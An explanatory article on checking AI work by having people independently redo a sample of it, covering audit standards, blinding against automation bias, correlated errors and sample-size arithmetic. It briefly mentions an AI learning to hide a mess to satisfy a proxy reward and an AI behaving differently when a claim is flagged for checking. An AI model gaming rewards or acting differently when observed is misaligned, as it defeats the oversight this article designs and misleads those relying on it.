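# Human Re-performance as a Check on AI Work, and Where It Stops Scaling

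## What human re-performance is

Human re-performance is a way to check the work of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A person does the same task independently of the system, and someone then compares the two results. For example, if an AI system decides which insurance claims to pay, an experienced assessor might decide some of the same claims from the documents and see the system's decisions only afterwards.

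The person who redoes the task is called the reproducer. When the reproducer's result differs from the AI's, either may be wrong, so the comparison gives a disagreement rate (the share of redone tasks on which the results differ), not an error rate. A separate step, called adjudication, determines which results, if any, were wrong.

Organisations usually redo only a sample of the outputs, because redoing all of them would save no labour over doing the work by hand. The sample can stay about the same size as volume grows, since a random sample of 200 estimates the error rate of a million outputs almost as precisely as that of ten thousand. But the method starts to fail when errors become rare, when a single task takes weeks to redo, or when the AI system is better at the task than anyone available to check it.

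### The auditing procedure

The term comes from auditing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, defines reperformance as the "independent execution of procedures or controls" that company staff originally carried out (paragraph .20). A control here is a routine check a company uses to prevent or catch errors. The standard also describes six other procedures. The right-hand column below applies each to an imaginary clerk who checks supplier invoices before the company pays them.

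| Procedure | What the auditor does | With the invoice clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks knowledgeable people | Asks the clerk how the check works |
| Observation | Watches others carry out a process | Sits beside the clerk for a morning |
| Inspection | Examines records, documents or physical assets | Looks for the clerk's signature on paid invoices |
| Confirmation | Gets a written reply directly from an outside party | Writes to a supplier to ask what the company owes |
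| Recalculation | Checks the arithmetic | Adds up the lines of an invoice |
| Analytical procedures | Tests whether figures relate plausibly to one another | Compares spending on parts with the number of machines built |
| Re-performance | Carries out the procedure again, independently | Matches invoices to orders and delivery notes |

The signature is good evidence that the clerk signed, but an auditor can only infer from it that the clerk also compared the invoice with the order, since a clerk in a hurry can sign without looking. An auditor who repeats the comparison doesn't need that inference to know whether the invoice was correct.

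This is why auditors rank evidence they obtain directly above indirect evidence. Each step between the event and the auditor can introduce a mistake or a self-serving account. The PCAOB states the ranking as a general rule, and the Irish audit regulator IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023) adds the example that watching someone apply a control is more reliable than asking about it. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which covers audits of internal controls, ranks four tests by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection, and re-performance.

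IAASA warns that this ranking has important exceptions. For example, evidence from an independent source may not be reliable if the source lacks the relevant knowledge. Re-performance also tests only the results of the original work, so it supports conclusions about the process behind them only indirectly. If the auditor matches forty invoices and finds all forty correct, the clerk may still have signed them without checking, in a month when the suppliers happened to make no mistakes.

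Re-performance can also be used outside accounting. *Reperformance in the Assurance Process* (2023), a factsheet from the Institute of Internal Auditors Australia (IIA-Australia), describes it as independently repeating an activity someone else has performed, and recommends it wherever an organisation must be sure that a process works correctly.

### From a clerk to an AI system

In re-performance of AI work, a person redoes work that a program did first. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) describes human checks on AI output that range from full re-performance to risk-based sampling of exceptions. It was published by COSO, a committee of five American accounting and auditing bodies whose internal control framework many companies follow. The guidance contrasts two ways of using an AI system that matches accounting entries to their supporting documents. If managers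 approve the entries using only the AI's output, COSO counts this as reliance on the AI and expects the same standard of evidence as for any other control over financial reporting. If the employee responsible redoes the matching, on all items or a sample, and documents the result, COSO does not count this as reliance.

COSO also names automatic processing of insurance claims as a typical use of generative AI. The following example uses a fictional insurer and invented figures to work out costs. Suppose the insurer's AI system assesses 10,000 claims a month, and each assessment ends in a decision to pay or refuse. A person needs 90 minutes to redo an assessment from the claim file and 15 minutes to review one, and their time costs $80 an hour.

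| | Time per claim | Cost per claim | Time for 10,000 claims | Cost for 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 15 minutes | $20 | 2,500 hours | $200,000 |
| Re-performance | 90 minutes | $120 | 15,000 hours | $1,200,000 |

At 160 working hours a month, redoing every claim would occupy about 94 people, and reviewing every claim about 16. The budget for reviewing every claim would therefore cover re-performing only one in six. The insurer should want to know what it gains from the extra 75 minutes per claim.

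### Why review is a different check

Review means examining the AI's output for faults without redoing the task. Most of what organisations call human oversight is review. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the FRC, the UK's audit regulator, defines the "human in the loop" as someone who directs, authorises or reviews a system's actions or outputs while it runs. A person can do all of this without attempting the task.

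For example, an insurer's AI might refuse a claim for water damage on the grounds that the leak began before the policy did, quoting a plumber's report as evidence. The reviewer opens the report, finds the quotation, confirms the policy dates, and approves the refusal in well under 15 minutes. But the file also contains a later letter in which the plumber corrects the date. The AI's explanation doesn't mention this letter, so checking the explanation doesn't lead the reviewer to it. A reproducer who hasn't seen the explanation has to read the file itself, and so has a fair chance of finding the letter.

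Re-performance provides an answer that someone reached without the AI's reasoning or its framing of the problem. This independence matters most for omissions, which the FRC lists among the five main deficiencies in the output of language models, alongside fabrications, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. A careful reader can often spot a contradiction on the page, but needs some independent idea of what should be there to notice what is missing. Time pressure makes this harder. An article in Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, argues that a hurried analyst who reviews a fluent AI answer is judging whether it is plausible, which is easier than establishing whether it is correct.

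Review takes less time than re-performance, and it lets the reviewer read the AI's reasons and object to a bad one. In a pay-or-refuse task, a reproducer compares only the one-word decision, so a correct refusal on absurd grounds passes without comment. The two methods can also overlap. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, includes among its conditions for effective human review that reviewers can do the task unaided and that they record a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation. A reviewer who fully meets both conditions is doing most of a reproducer's job and will need closer to a reproducer's 90 minutes.

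### Why a second run or a second AI is not a substitute

Both alternatives are far cheaper than a person. The simplest is to run the same program again. A language model's output varies somewhat between runs, and the FRC recommends repeated attempts to reduce the effect of that randomness. Repetition shows how stable an answer is but not whether it is right, because whatever misled the model the first time is still there the second time. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, compared configurations of a single model family on a document-labelling task and cautioned that agreement among them was not independent evidence. Similarly, the PCAOB tells auditors that gathering more evidence of the same type cannot compensate for its poor quality.

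A different AI model looks more promising, although the models' errors overlap. The FRC reasons that different models may have different capabilities and biases, so one may notice what another missed. COSO also recommends comparing models, but lists this separately from human checking. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the overlap is larger between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both answer a question wrongly, they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they chose at random among the three wrong options, they would match a third of the time.

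Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this matters. Let p₁ and p₂ be the error rates of two checkers and ρ the correlation between their errors, where zero means that they err independently. Then:

share of cases on which both err = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the insurer's AI is wrong on 5% of claims, which is 500 a month, and a second model is wrong on 10%. If only two decisions are possible, the models agree whenever both are wrong, so comparing their decisions misses those errors. If the models erred independently, they would both be wrong on 0.5% of claims, or 50 a month, and the comparison would expose the AI's other 450 errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the errors in their written verdicts. At that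 correlation, the two models would share about 213 errors, and more than two-fifths of the AI's mistakes would go unnoticed. In the worst case, the second model would repeat all 500.

Choosing the second model from another family does not reliably solve this. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity instead of their text, pairing models across families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The checker's own error rate also matters, and a less closely related model may make more errors.

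The formula applies equally to a person and an AI. A forged receipt can fool both, and then the reproducer's agreement is no better evidence than a second model's. The argument for a human reproducer is that a claims assessor learned the job differently from any language model and should therefore tend to make different mistakes. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about a particular task and group of people, and the model-to-model figures cannot confirm it.

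### Three uses of the comparison

An organisation can use re-performance to estimate an error rate. Suppose the insurer redoes a random sample of 200 of the month's claims, which takes 300 hours and costs 24,000 dollars, and adjudication finds that the AI was wrong on ten. Because the sample is random, the insurer can estimate that the AI was wrong on 5% of the month's claims, or about 500, with a margin of uncertainty that depends on the sample size. It can correct the ten errors it found, but it doesn't know which of the other 9,800 claims contain the remaining 490 or so.

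It can also use the same comparison to decide whether to accept a batch of work. Here the insurer holds back the month's decisions until the reproducers have finished, releases them if the errors stay under a limit it fixed in advance, and otherwise has people reassess the batch. Knowing whether errors are under the limit matters more than measuring the exact error rate, and so does speed, because claimants are waiting. A change to the system is a natural time for such a test. In one of COSO's examples, an AI agent posts accounting entries automatically when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and COSO wants staff to check a sample for accuracy after any change to that threshold.

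The remaining use is as a training signal, the feedback an AI system learns from. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) explains why such feedback is scarce, using the example of a cleaning robot. Ideally the robot would learn from a user who spends hours inspecting each office, but no one has the time, so its developers rely on substitutes that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained this way may learn to hide the mess under the rug. The paper proposes giving the system its real reward, the detailed human judgement, on only a small share of attempts. It suggests testing whether a system that receives its reward on a random 10% of attempts can learn nearly as fast as one that receives it every time.

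A reproducer's decision can serve as that occasional, labor-intensive reward. For the insurer, the easily collected substitute might be customer complaints, which would teach the AI to pay too readily because people seldom complain about money they should not have received. In counterfactual oversight, which builds on the same idea, the AI acts on its prediction of what a person would decide, and a person actually decides a small random share of cases.

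### Scalable oversight

*Concrete Problems* discusses the robot under scalable oversight, a term it uses to mean making good use of limited human supervision. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) use the term for the harder problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. One method they list is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges.

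The two definitions describe different shortages, one of time and the other of ability. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the shortage of time to come first. They argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand that output. They also know of no documented case in which a leading AI laboratory uses methods such as debate in production. If they are right about the order, sampled re-performance can still be very useful, since redoing only a sample saves the reproducers' time, though it doesn't improve their ability. A claims assessor who cannot decide a claim correctly in 90 minutes does not give the insurer a better standard by redoing two hundred of them.

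## Setting up an independent reproduction

If a claims assessor already knows that the AI refused a claim and works from a summary the AI wrote, the assessor's agreement is weak evidence that the refusal was right. Independence depends mostly on what the organisation decides before anyone starts: which part of the work to redo, what materials to use, who will do it, how long they will have, whether they may use AI, and when they will see the AI's answer.

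### The task and its materials

An insurer could ask the reproducer for the final decision on a claim, or for a single step, such as working out when a leak began. Redoing the whole decision covers every step, but a disagreement doesn't show which step went wrong. Redoing one step takes less work and locates errors more precisely, provided the reproducer doesn't start from something the AI produced earlier. The FRC describes a tool for auditors that extracts certain clauses from contracts, evaluates their risk, and calculates a risk score for each contract. Someone who redid only the evaluation, using the tool's extracts, could not discover that the tool had missed a clause, so it is safer to start from the original contract.

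Giving the reproducer the AI's instructions ensures that both attempt the same task, but it also passes on any fault in those instructions. In another of the FRC's examples, an AI tool follows a prompt to assess a company's controls one by one and then reach an overall view. The prompt doesn't include a step to look for weaknesses that several controls share, so the overall view may be too favourable. A person who follows the same prompt could easily make the same mistake. An insurer that wants to know whether its decisions are correct should therefore give reproducers the policy rules and the purpose of the task, and let them work out the steps.

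Background documents raise the same problem. The FRC imagines an auditor who gives the AI last year's partly outdated memo about a company. A reproducer who works from that memo may repeat the AI's error, while one who works from current records can expose it. Even then, the AI may have reasoned correctly from outdated information, so the organisation needs a record of what the AI and the reproducer each received.

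### The reproducer

The FRC wants reviewers to be competent enough to spot potential deficiencies in the output, which may take specialist expertise or knowledge of the company. Someone reproducing the work needs to be more competent still, because they have to reach the right answer without a draft to criticise.

Years of service are a poor guide to who can do this. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) tested 169 fingerprint examiners with a median of ten years' experience and found no significant correlation between accuracy and experience, although error rates varied substantially from one examiner to the next. It is better to test candidates on cases with known answers and retest them periodically, since assessors who rarely decide claims themselves may lose the skill.

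The time limit should be based on how long competent people take on ordinary cases, which is about 90 minutes for the insurer. Reproducers given much less time will skim the file, while those given much more may reach a better answer than the insurer's staff normally would have. The extra time helps find errors but makes the comparison between the AI and the staff it replaced unfair. Reproducers who run out of time should be able to record no conclusion, because a forced guess looks just like a considered decision in the results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, lists time and clear responsibilities among the conditions that make oversight effective. It warns that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means.

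It is harder to decide whether reproducers may use AI themselves. If they ask the same model to summarise the file, they start with its omissions, and a different model may well share some of them. But assessors in many offices now use AI for most tasks, and banning it could make them slower and less accurate than usual. A reasonable compromise is to allow tools that find or translate text, forbid those that select evidence or suggest a decision, and log what each reproducer used.

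### Blinding and automation bias

Blinding means hiding the AI's answer from the reproducer until the reproducer's own answer is final. For example, the insurer's software might lock the assessor's decision before it displays the AI's. The main reason for blinding is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured the effect on ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI, then examined the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool missed. The median reader detected 71% of these cancers (about ten) without the tool and 39% (between five and six) with it.

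On the 14 cancer-free mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%, so they weren't simply obeying the tool. The damage came from the cancers it left unmarked. Eye-tracking showed that readers' eyes settled on slightly fewer points per second in those images than when they had read them unaided. This was a pilot study with few readers, who always did the unaided round first, and the tool was wrong on nearly half of the cases, far more often than in real screening. According to AuntMinnie's trade news report, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers themselves advised caution in interpreting the results. Still, the same readers had found most of these cancers six weeks earlier, so a lack of skill cannot explain why they missed them.

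It is uncertain how well expertise protects people from being swayed by an AI's answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 40 mammograms, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The suggestions came from a simulated AI, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, so the numbers may not apply to a real product. In a smaller experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI marks swayed inexperienced readers but did not change the ratings of very experienced ones. An organisation that can hide the AI's answer from the people redoing the work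 doesn't need to know which of these results applies to its staff.

### Blind and non-blind checking of fingerprints

Fingerprint laboratories have long had a second examiner verify the first one's conclusion, and a famous mistake made them reconsider how. In March 2004, the FBI identified Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, as the source of a fingerprint on a bag of detonators found near the scene of the Madrid train bombings. Two more FBI examiners agreed, both knowing the first one's conclusion. Mayfield spent 14 days in custody before the FBI accepted that the print belonged to an Algerian man whom the Spanish police had identified. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) adds that examiners at the time could choose who verified their work. (The DOJ is the US Department of Justice.)

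An international panel of experts concluded that knowledge of the first result had biased the later examinations. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's 2006 report, *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, is more cautious. One of the later examiners admitted that respect for his colleagues had biased him, but the official verifier declined to be interviewed. The inspector general also gave weight to the same identification by Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed outside expert who had no FBI colleagues to please. However, Moses later described how his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", so he also knew the answer he was checking. His mistake is evidence against pressure from colleagues as the explanation, but not against the influence of a known result.

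The first examiner made a related error. He listed 15 features that the print from the bag shared with Mayfield's. Five of them were not on the true source's finger, and the inspector general concluded that the FBI had read them into a blurred print after seeing them in Mayfield's. The FBI now requires examiners to record their analysis of a crime-scene print before they look at any suspect's. Reproducers could similarly note the facts they consider decisive before they see the AI's reasons.

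Ulery and colleagues wanted to know how often such errors occur and whether a blind check would catch them. Each of their 169 examiners compared about 100 pairs of prints, and the researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. Examiners wrongly declared a match in six of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a rate of 0.1%. No two examiners made the same false match, and in five of the six cases a large majority of the others correctly ruled out a match. A blind second examiner would therefore probably have caught these errors.

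The opposite mistake, ruling out a true match, was much more common, at 7.5%. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, estimated that a blind second examiner would disagree with 81% of these wrong exclusions. They also retested 72 of the examiners on their own errors about seven months later, without telling them they had seen the prints before. The examiners reversed or withdrew 70% of their wrong exclusions. Much of the advantage of using a different person exists because a few examiners make a disproportionate share of the errors, so a randomly chosen colleague is likely to be more accurate than the one who made the error.

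But a blind check often shows that a case needs another look without supplying the correct answer. In the retest, examiners repeated 68 of the 226 wrong exclusions and replaced only 47 with the correct identification. In the other 111 cases, they found the comparison inconclusive or the print unusable.

Hiding the first result takes some care. If a laboratory verifies only matches, for example, the verifier knows that the first examiner found a match in every case. Ulery and colleagues recommend including cases with other conclusions. The FBI tried to construct decoy cases but found it too slow. Instead, it sends certain kinds of real case for blind verification, including exclusions and inconclusive results. A supervisor picks a verifier from a different team, who receives unmarked photographs without the computer screens that would reveal a database match. Examiners told the DOJ Office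 of the Inspector General that they could not guess the original conclusion. The insurer could similarly mix paid and refused claims, and remove the decision letter and any later complaint from each file.

Blinding can change the results a good deal. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* cites a European study of firearms casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had the higher professional status. This suggests that much of the agreement in non-blind checks comes from knowing the first answer, though more disagreement doesn't by itself mean more accuracy.

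### Why separate work can contain the same errors

Blinding stops one answer from influencing the other, but two people can still make the same mistake for the same reason. In the Mayfield case, ten features of the print from the bag were broadly consistent with both men's fingers, so a blind examiner would have seen the same resemblance. The FBI had found Mayfield by searching a database of tens of millions of people for the closest matches, which also tends to find people whose prints are misleadingly similar.

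In the fingerprint study by Ulery and colleagues, examiners wrongly excluded 5.3% of all the true matches they saw, including those with prints they judged unusable. If their errors were independent, two examiners would both exclude the same true match 0.28% of the time (0.053 × 0.053). The researchers estimated the actual rate at 0.85%, three times as high, because some pairs of prints are harder than others. In the earlier formula for shared errors, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11. Suppose the insurer's AI and its reproducers are each wrong on 5% of claims. If people redid all 10,000 of a month's claims, they and the AI would both be wrong on 25 claims if their errors were independent, and on about 77 with a correlation of 0.11. In a pay-or-refuse task, the comparison would reveal none of these shared errors, because the two wrong answers would match.

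Engineers had hoped to build very reliable software by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the outputs, which works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in a classic experiment, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. They had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification, without working together, and ran every version on a million test inputs. Even the worst version was right more than 99% of the time, but two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independence would predict.

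Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the causes of shared failures in *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment*. Some programmers had made equivalent logical mistakes. Others had made different mistakes, in quite different algorithms, that caused failures on the same inputs because those inputs were hard to handle correctly. The second finding is more awkward for re-performance, because a person and a language model may reason in completely different ways and still both go wrong on a badly worded policy clause.

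Whether people and language models err on the same cases seems to depend on the task. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested both on logic problems. Both tended to accept invalid arguments when the conclusions were believable. But on the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, people did much worse than the larger models and made different kinds of errors. These models are several generations old, and logic puzzles differ greatly from insurance claims. An organisation that wants to know how often its AI and its reproducers make mistakes on the same claims would have to measure this itself. It could, for instance, give both some old claims that a court has since settled and count how many both get wrong.

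### How UK audit guidance makes these choices

The FRC's March 2026 guidance contains four arrangements that range from full reproduction to almost none. In the accompanying announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC says the guidance codifies good practice and is the first of its kind from any audit regulator. The guidance's two detailed examples concern a hypothetical firm, so they illustrate what the regulator considers reasonable but are not evidence of how well it works.

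The fullest check comes when a firm releases a new tool to a few teams before certifying it. These teams often carry out alternative procedures in full alongside the AI. The guidance doesn't specify whether the team or the tool should finish first, and a team that has read the tool's output is no longer re-performing the work blind.

Forming an independent view of only part of the output takes less work. If an AI tool lists the risks of serious misstatement in a company's accounts, the auditor might draw up their own list and compare the two. This is a good way to find omissions, at least if the auditor writes their list before reading the AI's.

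In the first detailed example, a tool summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings, and the firm requires auditors to read the minutes themselves. The firm considered whether a more complex tool might make the reading unnecessary, but doubted that current models could be consistently good enough. Because auditors read the minutes, the firm also accepts more errors from the tool during certification than it otherwise would. The reading is therefore important, but the summary puts it at some risk because it is meant to focus the auditor's attention. An auditor who skims whatever the summary leaves out is in much the same position as the mammography readers looking at an unmarked cancer.

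The firm trains its staff to watch for automation bias. The FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI also relies on awareness and training. It mentions automation bias briefly in several places, although Daniel Clark, who chairs the technology board of ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, complains in *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) that it confines the subject to a single paragraph. The radiologists' results suggest that changing the order of work would be more dependable than awareness and training.

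In the remaining example, the contract-scoring tool described above, auditors examine in detail the contracts that score above a threshold. Nobody reviews the scores individually, although the tool can refer doubtful cases to a person and auditors check that the overall output fits their understanding of the company. The firm relies instead on the tool's performance in tests before release. If the tool wrongly gives a contract a low score, no one may ever read it. Auditors are supposed to watch for signs of such errors, but they do so while examining the high-scoring contracts. Having someone score a few low-scoring contracts from scratch would be a more direct test.

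### Recording the set-up and noticing when it fails

To interpret the claim that "a human agreed with the AI in 97% of cases", a reader needs to know who the human was, what materials they worked from, and whether they had seen the AI's answer. Researchers who compare AI systems with human baselines, as the evaluator METR does for software tasks, need to report similar details. *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations* (Wei, Paskov et al., 2025) provides a checklist covering a baseline's design, recruitment, execution, analysis and documentation. The team applied it to 115 published baselines and found that existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support reliable comparisons between people and AI. A baseline measures how a group of people perform, whereas a reproduction checks particular outputs,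 but most of the details worth recording are the same.

Those records also help an organisation notice when a set-up has stopped working. The clearest sign is agreement that is too high. When only two answers are possible:

disagreement rate = AI's error rate + reproducer's error rate − 2 × share of cases on which both err

If the AI and the reproducers are each wrong on 5% of claims, and their errors have the correlation of 0.11 from the fingerprint study, they should disagree on about 8.5% of claims, or 17 in a sample of 200. If the reproducers report only two disagreements, then both sides are far more accurate than the insurer believed, they share many more errors than that correlation implies, or the reproducers are copying.

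The FBI had this kind of warning before the Mayfield case. Any disagreement between an examiner and a verifier had to go to a supervisor or the unit chief. The chief told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he had not had to resolve any since taking the post in 2001, though his unit had made thousands of identifications in that time. The inspector general noted that examiners who expect a check may be especially careful, but also that verification may not have been screening out much. After the FBI changed its procedures, every examiner interviewed could recall at least a few disagreements.

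An assessor has probably reviewed the AI's answer if they finish a 90-minute reproduction in 15 minutes, or if their notes repeat the AI's phrasing or its odd mistake in a policy number. An insurer that suspects a leak can ask reproducers to guess the AI's decision before they see it, then check whether the guesses are more accurate than the reproducers' own decisions would explain.

Very low agreement can also point to a faulty set-up. If reproducers and the AI suddenly differ on a third of claims, the AI may have got worse, but the reproducers may instead have been using last year's policy terms, which is worth checking first.

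## Choosing which outputs to reproduce and how many

An insurer with a sound way to redo claims still has to choose which ones to redo. The PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, gives auditors three options: test every item, specific items, or a sample.

Testing everything makes sense when there are only a few large items, or when a program can run the test. It isn't practical for the insurer's 10,000 claims, but the insurer could redo all twelve above $1 million and sample the rest.

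An auditor who tests specific items picks those that look suspicious, have a history of error or exceed a certain amount. This is a good way to find errors but a bad way to estimate how common they are, and the PCAOB states that the results "cannot be projected to the entire population". Suppose an assessor picks 100 odd-looking claims out of 10,000 and finds that the AI was wrong on 20. If the assessor is good at spotting errors, the error rate among the other 9,900 is well below 20%, but if the AI's typical mistakes look ordinary, the rate could be higher than 20%.

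An auditor can draw a conclusion about the whole population only from a properly drawn sample. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, says that every item in the population should have a chance of selection, so the list the auditor draws from matters as much as the draw. Nobody can find missing items by sampling recorded ones, so an auditor looking for sales that a company never recorded should sample its shipping documents. The insurer would have the same problem if its AI also sorted the incoming mail and filed some claims as general correspondence. Those claims would never reach the list of 10,000 decisions, and the insurer would have to sample the mail to find them.

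### Drawing the sample

Claims should be selected at random because the calculations in this section depend on knowing each claim's chance of selection. For some tests, the PCAOB also accepts haphazard selection, which means picking items without any deliberate pattern. But a person who picks this way may avoid thick files without noticing, and those may be the ones the AI gets wrong.

The selection should also be unpredictable. The PCAOB warns that people may carry out a procedure differently when someone is watching. Similarly, a supplier that knew which claims the insurer would redo could run a more expensive model on those. An AI system might also behave differently if a field in the file marked the claim for checking. Taking every hundredth claim from a random starting point counts as random-based selection under the audit standard, but anyone who learns of one selected claim can work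 out the others. A separate random draw for each claim avoids this. Unpredictability matters even more when an organisation penalises the errors it finds.

The simplest safeguard is to draw the sample after the AI has made its decisions and the insurer has stored them, so that nobody can give the sampled claims special treatment or correct them before the comparison. The sample should cover the whole month, since a software update on the 20th could change the error rate.

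Reproducers will sometimes find that half the documents in a sampled file are missing and want to take the next file instead. If they replace the file, the sample no longer represents the difficult claims. For tests of controls, the PCAOB tells auditors to ordinarily count an item they cannot test as a failure. The insurer could calculate its error rate twice, counting the claims it could not reproduce first as correct and then as wrong, and see whether the difference would change its decision.

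### What a clean sample proves

The calculations below assume that the reproducer is always right and so finds every error in the sample. Real reproducers make mistakes, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Suppose the AI is wrong on a share p of a very large number of claims. A randomly chosen claim is then correct with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean sample (one with no errors) is unlikely. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

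(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The table applies the formula to the insurer, whose reproducers take 90 minutes per claim at $80 an hour.

| Claims redone, all correct | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 90 hours | $7,200 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 300 hours | $24,000 |
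| 300 | 1.0% | 450 hours | $36,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4,500 hours | $360,000 |

The row for 60 matches an example in the PCAOB's standard. An auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate may accept the result if a sample of 60 items has no failures. If it has two or more, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is too high.

One error in 300 reproductions raises the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%. An insurer that accepts a month's work only if all 300 reproductions are correct will often reject good work. If the AI's true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the work has only a 22% chance of passing. The PCAOB treats this kind of mistake as less serious than accepting bad work, because the extra checks that follow a rejection ordinarily lead the auditor to the correct conclusion. But those checks take a lot of time, at 90 minutes each. The insurer could instead allow one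 error, but it would then need about 470 reproductions to support the same 1% limit.

The formula holds even if the AI's errors are related. If an AI system makes the same mistake on every claim with a certain policy clause, a random draw still picks up those claims in proportion to their number. But the result applies only to the claims the insurer drew from. If the supplier updates the model in June, a May sample with no errors is weak evidence about June's decisions.

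### Volume and rarity

The next table shows how many randomly chosen outputs must be reproduced for a 95% chance of including at least one wrong output when 1% of all outputs are wrong. If none of those reproductions finds an error, the same number supports an upper limit of 1% on the error rate, at 95% confidence.

| Outputs in the batch | Reproductions needed | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 258 | 26% |
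| 10,000 | 294 | 2.9% |
| 100,000 | 298 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 299 | 0.03% |

Each draw has a 1% chance of hitting an error whether the batch contains ten thousand outputs or a million. Small batches need slightly fewer reproductions only because the sample uses up a noticeable part of the batch. The PCAOB says population size has "virtually no effect" on sample size unless the population is very small. An insurer whose volume grows a hundredfold could therefore keep the same number of people reproducing outputs.

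Rarity has a much larger effect. If a batch of N outputs contains k bad ones, a random sample of n misses all of them with a probability of about (1 − n/N)ᵏ. For the insurer's 10,000 claims:

| Bad outputs among 10,000 | Reproductions for a 95% chance of meeting one | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 59 | 89 hours | $7,080 |
| 100 | 294 | 441 hours | $35,280 |
| 10 | about 2,600 | 3,900 hours | $312,000 |
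| 1 | 9,500 | 14,250 hours | $1,140,000 |

If only one output is bad, the chance of finding it equals the share of outputs that people redo, so a 95% chance requires redoing 95% of the work. That costs almost as much as the $1.2 million for redoing everything. If ten outputs are bad, the usual sample of 300 would contain none of them about 74% of the time.

Even a sample of 2,600 would contain only 2.6 of the ten bad outputs on average. That sample may be enough if the errors have a common cause that the insurer can trace from one example, but not if each error is different and serious.

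When the aim is to estimate a rate, the insurer can spread the work over time. Redoing 300 claims a month for ten months gives 3,000 reproductions from 100,000 claims, a sampling rate of 3%. If all are correct, the error rate over the whole period is probably below 0.1%. The AI system may have changed during those ten months, so the 0.1% limit may apply only to the average of several versions. The insurer also gets its answer long after it has acted on most of the decisions, which is too late if one wrong decision could do irreparable harm.

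### Sampling some groups more heavily

Stratified sampling divides the outputs into groups and draws a random sample from each. The PCAOB notes that this can reduce the sample size an auditor needs if the items within each group are fairly similar. It requires auditors who stratify to project each group's errors separately and then add them up.

Suppose the insurer divides the month's claims into 1,000 complex and 9,000 routine ones, and redoes 100 of each.

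| Group | Claims | Redone | Errors found | Claims each one represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 1,000 | 100 | 23 | 10 | 230 |
| Routine | 9,000 | 100 | 3 | 90 | 270 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 26 | | 500 |

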